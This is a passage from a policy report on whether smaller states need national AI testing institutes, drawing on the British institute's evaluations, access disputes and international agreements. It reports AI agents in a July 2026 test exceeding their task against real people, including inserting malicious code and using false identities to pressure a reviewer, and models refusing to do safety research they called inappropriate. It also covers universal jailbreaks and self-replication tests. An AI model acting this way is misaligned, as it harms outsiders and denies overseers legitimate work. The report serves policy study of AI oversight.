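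An institute can limit this bias by deciding before a test what result would count as reassuring, and by publishing a reassuring result as prominently as a worrying one. The government could also ask outsiders to compare the institute's warnings with what later happened. Few organisations tell their ministry that their subject is less important than people thought, so I would not rely on the institute to do this by itself, as the Swedish commission's plan partly did.

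An institute also faces pressure to understate risk, because it depends on developers for access and its government is promoting AI and may not welcome bad news. The opposing pressures need not cancel out, since an institute could exaggerate distant dangers while not being critical enough of a particular company's model.

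## The view that a state needs a testing institute of its own

A government without testers of its own has to rely on others' accounts of what a frontier model can do. The developer knows the model best but also wants to sell it. An allied government may also know a lot, but it decides what to share and when. Supporters of national institutes think no state should accept this reliance on others in matters of national security.

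### The German case for an institute

The German digital industry association Bitkom made the fullest version of this argument in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (June 2026). It argued that the federal government lacked a detailed enough picture of frontier models and their effects. Bitkom wanted an institute to test current and forthcoming models and report regularly to the chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries concerned with security. The institute would not enforce rules, and it would leave data protection, employment and AI ethics to others.

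Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, which can easily support an institute that has no power over them. But its account of what the government lacked was fair, since no German body took part when Anthropic released Mythos. Bitkom asked for at least €100 million over the first two years but, to prevent waste, wanted the government to release the money only as the institute recruited first-rate technical staff.

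Baum and his colleagues at DFKI, the security research centre CISPA, Oxford and Freiburg wanted a broader institute. CERTAIN describes their concept's guiding idea as enabling AI rather than slowing it down. According to Wählisch, the DFKI researchers want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing. An institute with that remit could help people AI is already harming, but it would repeat some of the market surveillance authorities' work and leave fewer specialists for frontier models. Bitkom's narrower remit suits the national security argument better.

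Pralle and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, think the German debate is converging on a scientific body that helps the government make informed decisions. In the proposals they describe, the institute would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control, as well as cyberattacks. The government expects the institute to share security-relevant findings with businesses and civil society. This matters because a hospital or power company usually has to repair its own systems.

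Another reason for a state to have its own testers, even if its allies share their test results, is to interpret those results. Suppose Britain tells Denmark that a new model could not complete a dangerous task. Danish officials would need to know whether the model is harmless or the British team gave up too soon, and people who have never run such a test would find that hard to judge.

An institute would still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, but the government would be better off because it would not also have to rely on the developer for conclusions about the model.

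### Testing a model before most people can use it

The British institute's work on Anthropic's Mythos models is the best recent example of what a government can learn from such testing. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

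The harder test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from looking around to taking over the whole network. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so it could probably have done better with a higher one.

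The model failed on a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office computers, so the attempt didn't properly test its skill on the rest. A newer version soon did better, solving the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

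The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how well the model would do against good defences. Even with that uncertainty, a ministry can use the finding to decide which organisations to warn first.

The institute has also measured how long such abilities remain limited to closed models. According to AISI, recent models with downloadable weights perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer figure holds for Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities would become available to download between August and November 2026. This rough extrapolation helps a government estimate how long its hospitals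 have to prepare.

### Attacking the safeguards

A company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second model to check the answers. The institute's staff pose as attackers to see how well this works. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they found one in every system they tested.

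Some systems were much harder to break than others. The report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the second. Safeguards were often weaker for other kinds of request, and basic attacks worked on some recent systems.

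The institute also found that more capable models are hardly better at resisting attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness, so a government can't assume that the newest model is the best protected. It has to test each one or ask someone who has. The published comparison does not name the two models, so a foreign tax authority choosing between products would learn that robustness can differ greatly but not which product to avoid.

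### Chemistry and biology

The institute has written two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025, the best models had scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the specialists' score.

The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval, presumably the conventional 95%, runs from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% among those who used the models.

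This is still a large effect, and the institute had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check its scoring. The result can be consistent with the study that Germany's TAB described, in which mid-2025 models helped undergraduates in the laboratory no more than the internet did, because a person can write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. The institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and it hoped to publish more of those results. A government with evidence on both planning and laboratory work can ask where the remaining difficulty lies and how quickly it is shrinking.

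### Loss of control

The institute can test for abilities that a future model would need to escape human control, though nobody can test directly whether one will. One set of tasks covers self-replication, in which a model would copy itself to other computers. It would have to obtain money and computing power, install itself and avoid removal. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%.

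The models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to install themselves on it and stay there. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents. In 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had not seen any try without instructions.

A model might be able to do harm and never attempt it, so its behaviour matters as well as its ability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The institute found no sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning.

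A model that recognises a test might behave well only while being tested. When the institute asked the models to tell its tests from real use, they did little better than guessing. This makes the result more reassuring, but the institute tried only a limited set of scenarios and did not look for other kinds of misbehaviour. The result was also soon out of date, because the paper appeared in April 2026 and in July a newer model misbehaved in one of the institute's own tests.

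### Advice to ministers

Much of the institute's advice is private. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, mentions exercises and briefings for national security officials and other parts of government. By then, the institute had tested more than 30 models, about twice as many as it had by March 2025.

The best public example is de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's directors sent on 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability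 to control it. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

A minister could have read similar warnings from the companies themselves, but the directors have no model to sell and can ask their own staff how good the evidence is. They also told the prime minister how unsure they were, which a company or a campaign group has less reason to do.

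### Standards and tools

An institute can also influence how others test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British testing software. In one of the international network's joint exercises, the British institute led the cybersecurity tests of AI agents, while Singapore's led those on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's tests used two models and nine languages. The members mainly wanted to find out what goes wrong when institutes test agents, to improve their methods.

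Formal standards are still being developed. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute hoped these might later inform technical standards. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. A country without an institute can comment on proposed standards, but it will have less experience of its own to draw on.

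### A place for specialists to work

The British institute has more than 250 staff, according to Bitkom, about seven times as many as the EU AI Office had in the unit meant to enforce the rules on frontier models. It assembled its first team of researchers and industry experts within eleven weeks. The pay is still lower than in the private sector, so the work itself must be part of the attraction. It includes research that universities would struggle to do, such as a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*.

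Bitkom thinks this reputation also helps with access, because companies learn from competent testers. That is plausible, but Britain also started early and has close ties with the United States, and it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

So that the German institute can compete for the same people, Bitkom wants it to be a state-owned limited company, exempt from the rule that stops publicly funded bodies from paying more than the federal civil service does. Pralle and colleagues also propose this legal form.

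### What the eleven countries have instead

The table uses public information to compare these functions with the nearest equivalents in the countries without a dedicated institute.

| Function | Nearest equivalent | No equivalent found |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before general release | Germany's new institute has the task, but no results have appeared | The other ten |
| Attacking safeguards | Germany's BSI issues guidance on the risks of language models | All eleven |
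| Chemical and biological risk | Sweden's FOI and the Dutch TNO and RIVM have specialists but no known tests of frontier models | All eleven |
| Loss of control | Germany's institute is to study it increasingly | The other ten |
| Regular advice to ministers | Dutch intelligence analysis and TNO studies; Swedish reports on AI-driven cyber threats; planned in Germany | Italy, Spain, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland, New Zealand |
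| Standards and tools | Germany's BSI writes criteria for AI cloud services; Sweden is planning work on standards | All eleven, for testing software like Inspect |
| Employing frontier testers | Germany borrows staff from two agencies; Sweden's FOI has AI researchers | The other nine |

The gap is widest for safeguards and biology, where a government needs both specialists and unusual access to the model. It is narrower for advice, because a good analyst can learn a lot from published work. The AI Office could in principle supply some of the missing tests for the EU countries, but it has not announced any.

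### Whether the testing has changed anything

The best evidence that developers have acted on the institute's findings comes from its work on safeguards. Beaumont reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and that the institute's collaboration with developers led to fixes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, though their source is the annual report of the institute's parent department.

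Beaumont had an obvious interest in presenting the year as a success. Still, a company that receives a working attack on its product has good reason to block it, and the institute could hardly invent fixes, because its partners would know. State testing therefore probably led to some changes. Their importance is much less clear, because Beaumont does not list the fixes or say whether the companies would soon have found the same weaknesses themselves.

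The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is weaker evidence for state testing than it appears. The institute was comparing two different systems, and it attributes the general improvement to measures that several companies took, including extra monitoring and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks. Its own work probably contributed to the effort on jailbreaks, but measuring that contribution would require comparing similar models with and without state testing, which nobody has done.

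The evidence that the institute has influenced releases is weaker still. Neither Beaumont nor Cavanaugh and Camilleri name a model that a developer delayed or withdrew because of the institute's findings. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but the institute's account of its tests does not suggest that the tests were the reason.

The institute's influence on the British government is easier to trace. When Burnham read from the directors' letter, he said that the institute had prompted his intervention, along with conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The same day, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry had added to the pressure to act. The letter probably made him act sooner and speak more bluntly,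 but it did not change the direction of his policy.

### An institute that cannot give orders

Critics can reasonably ask whether the institute is worth having if it can't make a company do anything. Wählisch warns that the German institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing unless the government decides in advance who will act on it. He also notes that a company can mention state testing in its own reports without revealing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate, in which case the test could serve mainly as advertising.

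AISI, the British institute, says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers and prefers to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. That leaves ministers with little more than persuasion if a company refuses to fix a serious fault.

An institute in an EU country could ask a regulator to act on its findings. If German testers found a dangerous weakness and the developer ignored it, they could alert the AI Office, which can order the company to reduce the risk. To keep developers from becoming more guarded, an agreement could specify in advance which findings would go to the Office, perhaps only serious dangers that the company has failed to address within a fixed time.

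### Dependence on the companies and on Washington

The institute's access to models depends on goodwill, which weakened in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request concerned models launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

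Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained its access after 17 days, but conclude that it can no longer take this access for granted. They want it to rely less on early access and do more in other fields, such as methods for verifying what an AI agent has done. They also want it to help British testing companies meet the standards that government buyers need.

This episode weakens the argument for national institutes. Britain had the most experienced institute in Europe and still lost early access to several leading models because of a decision in Washington. A new Dutch or Swedish institute would have less to offer the companies and could not expect better treatment.

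But it also shows the danger of depending on an ally's results. If Britain could not test the models, it had no results to share with Denmark or Norway. A country with its own testers could at least have examined the public versions as soon as they came out, without anyone's permission. It would have learned less than from a test with the safeguards removed, and later than it wanted.

### The American institute's new mission

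A new government can also change an institute's purpose. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security, innovation and the competitiveness of American companies. Its name may have changed again. In October 2026, AISI mentioned working with a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same body.

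Critics can argue that a government should not spend years building an institution that the next government may use to promote domestic industry instead. Wählisch recommends stable funding, openly stated research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. These would help, though a determined government could remove all of them.

American testing continued under the new mission. A senior official told Politico in September 2026 that the United States reviewed every new frontier model before companies shared it with foreign partners. The change is more serious for countries that hoped to rely on American results, because they had no say in it. The Dutch government, for example, could change the priorities of a Dutch institute, but it can do very little about priorities set in Washington.

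### The July 2026 incident

The last objection is that testing itself can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models worked on simulated networks in 122 runs. The institute had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations.

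The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm and has found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

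Both actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run. The rest came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left online. The instructions in some runs also misled the agent into believing it could not solve the task by the intended route. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. The institute does not yet know to what extent the agents understood that the people were real.

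Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute had no system for watching the tests as they ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. Afterwards, it searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

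The institute also paused its most dangerous cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most of its testing only around the beginning of October, after tightening its controls with help from Britain's cybersecurity centre. In late September, it was not running its riskiest cyber tests and did not have early access to some of the newest American models.

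Supporters can point out that private testing was no safer. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found four incidents involving Claude in cyber tests that an outside evaluator had built. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites an NBC News report that a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Companies will keep testing whether or not governments have institutes, and the British institute published its mistakes in enough detail for others to learn from them.

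This answers the claim that state testing is uniquely dangerous, but it does not show that every country should start running such tests. If an institute with more than 250 staff could misjudge the risk, a new team of 20 could too. The new team could begin with safeguards and biology questions, which don't require giving an agent open internet access, and leave the most dangerous cyber tests to larger institutes until its controls are as good as theirs.

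## Can a state without an institute get access to models and test results?

A government has less reason to found a testing institute if it can get frontier models, or test results it trusts, another way. It can make an agreement with a developer, work through the EU, ask an ally's institute, follow the international network, open an account like any other customer, or download a model whose weights are public. Events in 2026 tested most of these routes and showed that the American government could close several.

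### Six routes to a frontier model

| Route | What a government can learn | How early | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | Most of what it wants to know, if the developer weakens the safeguards for the tests | Before release | The developer or the American government |
| The EU | What ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learns about hacking, and what the AI Office obtains with its legal power to demand access | Mostly after release | The developer or the American government, for ENISA's access; the EU bodies, for the results |
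| An ally's institute | Published reports and any private briefings | Briefings possibly before release, reports usually later | The ally, or whoever cuts off the ally |
| The international network | Testing methods and results that nobody considers sensitive | Usually after release | The network's members |
| A customer account | How the public version behaves with its safeguards on | On the day of release | The developer or the American government |
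| Open weights | Almost anything, including how the model behaves without safeguards | Months after the best closed models | Nobody, once the government has a copy |

Developers can offer the most access, because only they can supply an unreleased model or turn off a model's filters. A state does not need an institute to sign an access agreement with a developer. In Sweden, the signals intelligence agency, FRA, could sign one as the country's contact point for developers. But a developer has little reason to show an unreleased model to an agency that has no testers.

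A customer account is much easier to get, and the cost is modest. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos technology, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. At those prices, ten attempts at the British institute's simulated network attack, each using the full 100 million tokens allowed, would cost between $10,000 and $50,000.

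Fable 5 has safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so many of the tests a government paid to run would probably end in a refusal. The government would also be giving its secret test questions to Anthropic, which says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

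Any state can read an ally's published results for free. In September, Narayan (2026) described one such result to the British parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. The institute had reported in May that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Danish and British officials can both use this result for planning, but it does not show what a particular model could do to a particular hospital.

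Allies may tell each other more in private. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. By June 2026 the alliance had warned company leaders to react faster to AI's effect on cyber risks (Aerdts, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*). New Zealand's security services may therefore see findings that Ireland's or Switzerland's do not. Outsiders cannot check whether they do, but if they do, New Zealand has a better reason than most to go without an institute.

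### Who had Mythos, and when

Anthropic first shared Mythos at the start of April 2026 through Project Glasswing, in which selected companies used the model to strengthen their software against AI cyberattacks. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* lists Apple and Nvidia among them. By early June, the group had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek. Some companies outside the United States could therefore use the model before their governments could.

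The British institute tested Mythos that spring, while the EU was still asking for access. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported in June that there had been no official word of the EU getting access from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg had written that ENISA would receive Mythos, but the agency could not comment after several days of requests.

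On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had the earlier version. It did this in collaboration with the American government, which was also using Mythos on its own computers. An American official said the model had found weaknesses in classified systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

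ENISA had to wait until September for access to Mythos 5. On 10 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the agency had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received it three months earlier, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months.

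Anthropic had already launched a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA could not access this version for the time being. It also reported that Anthropic had promised access to Mythos 5 three months earlier, which would have been around that model's launch. An American export order followed within days of the launch and probably explains part of the delay.

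ENISA did better with OpenAI. Regnier said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only a week before. Access through the EU is therefore not always slow, and its speed depends a good deal on the company and on whether the US government objects.

Even if ENISA gets access quickly, member states still have some work to do. The agency was testing how well Mythos finds software weaknesses, which does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. A national cybersecurity agency would also need ENISA to share its results. There is no public sign that any of the eleven governments ran its own tests of Mythos.

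### The export order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Citing national security, the government required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

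Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which this method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It thought this was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

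Anthropic's version is plausible, since the company had warned at the launch that limited jailbreaks were likely. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of the people using their AI.

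The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, which The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) describes as American. The British institute was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so the order blocked its access for about six weeks at most. On 31 August, Aerdts told the Dutch parliament that the restrictions had recently ended.

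### Whether a Dutch institute would have helped

In the same answers, Aerdts admitted that the cabinet had received no warning of the American decision. An institute would probably not have changed that, because Anthropic itself seems to have learned of the order only when the letter arrived, and it shut the models down the same day.

A Dutch institute could not have kept the models running either, because most of its staff would have been Dutch citizens and therefore foreign nationals under the order. Britain's institute had spent part of the spring testing Fable's safeguards with American officials and private testers, and this did not prevent the order.

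An institute might have helped the Dutch government in the following weeks, when it had to decide how seriously to take the affair. The US government thought the safeguards were inadequate, while Anthropic considered them the strongest on the market. Anthropic said that its own teams, the two governments' testers and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. British officials could compare this account with their own notes, but Dutch officials had only the company's statement and news reports.

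On 30 June, Aerdts wrote for the Dutch cabinet that it was impossible to establish the real impact of models like Mythos because public technical details were lacking. This slightly overstated the problem, since the British institute had already published detailed results for Mythos Preview. But those results came from simulated networks without defenders. The Dutch government still had to work out what they meant for the country's water boards and hospitals, and the cabinet was then reviewing how best to keep technical knowledge of AI within the government.

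Contingency planning, a much cheaper measure, would have helped with the loss of the models themselves. The Dutch cybersecurity act, in force since 15 August 2026, requires organisations such as operators of vital infrastructure to plan for interruptions to their networks and systems. Aerdts told parliament that these plans must account for the possible loss of frontier models. The cabinet lets each organisation decide what it needs and will not write exit strategies for them.

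### The Dutch case for less advanced models

The cabinet doubted that the country had lost much. Aerdts pointed out that American customers had also lost access to the models, so Dutch companies had not fallen behind American ones, and that good alternatives remained. The cabinet also repeated its earlier argument that finding software flaws often does not require the most advanced model.

Its two further reasons were that open models were catching up and that the difference between frontier models and lesser ones might be smaller than the companies suggested in their announcements. In August, Aerdts added that much of what a model can do comes from the "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and organises its work. If that is right, a Dutch agency could build a good harness for an open model and get useful results without anyone's permission.

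Anthropic's account of the jailbreak supports this, since other models could find the same flaws. But on a harder task, the simulated network attack in the British tests, Mythos Preview got clearly further than the next best model. Many models can find a single flaw, but the best ones seem to have a real advantage in combining flaws into a complete attack.

The cabinet concedes part of this. It acknowledges that Europe has no model comparable to Fable or Mythos, and that companies without such models may in time be less able to find and fix their own weaknesses. It therefore wants to secure access together with EU partners and other middle powers. Its argument is also partly circular, because the claim that the best models are only slightly better is itself a test result. The next release could make that claim false, so a government that relies on it needs someone to keep checking it.

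### Whether Britain did better

Britain got access to Mythos before the EU did. Its institute was testing the first version in the spring, and it was running Mythos 5 nearly seven weeks before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access. The institute had also tested Fable's safeguards before the public could use the model. Britain kept what it had learned from these tests when the American order came.

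Its advantage did not last through September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had done so with one of its models, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Only American organisations received it, though Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to partners abroad. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

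In the same week, the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that ENISA also had by 10 September. For a few days, the world's best-known safety institute and an EU agency with no such mandate could both use OpenAI's newest model, but neither could use Anthropic's. ENISA also had the older Mythos 5 to work on.

The White House's request later that month delayed further models, but the institute has since regained its access. In a parliamentary answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. He did not say how many of these models it tests, or how long before deployment.

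Britain's institute gave the country a head start of weeks or months on most models and staff who could interpret what they saw, but no right to access future models. A new institute in a smaller country should expect less, at least at first.

### Norway's agreement with Britain

A state can also seek help from a country that already has testers. On 12 November 2026, the British and Norwegian ministers for AI and digitalisation, Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Under the statement, the British institute and AI Norway, the public body named as its partner, are to share good practice in AI security, testing and evaluation, with the two countries' cybersecurity agencies involved. They are also to exchange knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems.

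This is a useful start for a country with no testers, because how to run a test is hard to learn from published reports. But the ministers only "committed to explore" these areas. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on each side's policies and available resources. It does not mention access to models or to unpublished results.

Britain could not promise much more than this even if it wanted to, because its own access depends on the developers, who have not agreed to let Norwegian officials see what the institute finds. A stronger agreement would need the companies' consent, or at least a list of the kinds of findings that Britain may share without it. Urgent warnings about flaws in widely used software would be a sensible first entry on that list.

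The defence part of the statement may prove more practical. The ministers want the British defence taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI to look for chances to develop and test military uses of AI together. This could give Norwegian specialists some experience of testing, though they would be testing whether a system works for soldiers, while a safety institute studies how people could misuse a model.

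### The Nordic-Baltic plan for 2027

Six days before signing the statement with Britain, Micaelsen announced in Copenhagen that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), Norway will follow up the "call for control" that its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched in September. In it, they say AI must remain under human direction and oversight.

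So far this commits Norway to an agenda and the other governments to very little. The joint statement the ministers adopted in Copenhagen was about digital sovereignty. It says that the region relies too heavily on a few suppliers and points to closer cooperation on buying cloud services and protecting undersea cables. None of this gives anyone access to a frontier model.

The forum is nonetheless a natural place to propose a shared testing team, because it brings together Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, none of which has an institute. A minimum team would cost £6 million to £15 million a year, so each country would pay £1.5 million to £3.75 million if they shared the cost equally. Sweden's FOI could contribute its biologists. The governments would have to agree on who may see secret results, which should be easier now that all four are in NATO. Norway's announcement does not include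 a shared team, but its year as chair has not begun.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a version with the list of signatories, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Of the eleven countries, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed. The other governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States and Google are not on the list.

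The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing tools and the results of stress tests. This would help countries without an institute most, because they would receive results without having any to contribute. But the signatories would leave out the sensitive findings that ministries most need, such as which safeguards fail and how.

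Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also commit to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators" where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could reasonably refuse a government that has no qualified evaluators to send. Finland or Norway could hire a private testing organisation, but the government would need officials who know enough to choose a good one and check its work.

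The declaration is weaker on warnings. The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and early warnings, but in the details they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely news of serious incidents and say they will explore whether a mechanism for doing so would help. The United States did not sign the declaration, and nothing in it would have obliged the American government to tell the Dutch government about the June order even if it had.

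*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. That is a fair description of its legal force, but the declaration could still prove useful if the repository is set up and the British and Canadian institutes put detailed results in it.

### What the network shares

The declaration also recognises that the international network of institutes can make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. At their first meeting, in 2024, the network's members committed to share research, technical tools and the results of their own evaluations with one another "as appropriate", which leaves each institute free to decide what to hold back.

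*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the British and American institutes share some things by default, including evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident. It recommends that they decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and, once a model has been released, the results of its pre-deployment tests. It advises against sharing test results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, or detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies by default, though the institutes might share some of these with a trusted ally.

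Institutes have good reasons to be cautious about sharing this material. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A company whose secrets leaked through a foreign partner might stop cooperating with the institute that shared them, and a detailed method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities would be useful to a criminal. A country without an institute also has little to offer in exchange and perhaps nobody trained to handle the material.

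This is advice to the institutes, not a record of what they do, and they may share more in private than outsiders know. But no public commitment obliges the network to give sensitive results even to its own members, let alone to non-members such as Switzerland and New Zealand. The European Commission represents the EU countries in the network. If it received a sensitive British or Canadian result, it would probably need permission from the institute that produced it before sharing it with Denmark or Ireland.

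## What explains the choices, and why Germany reversed its own

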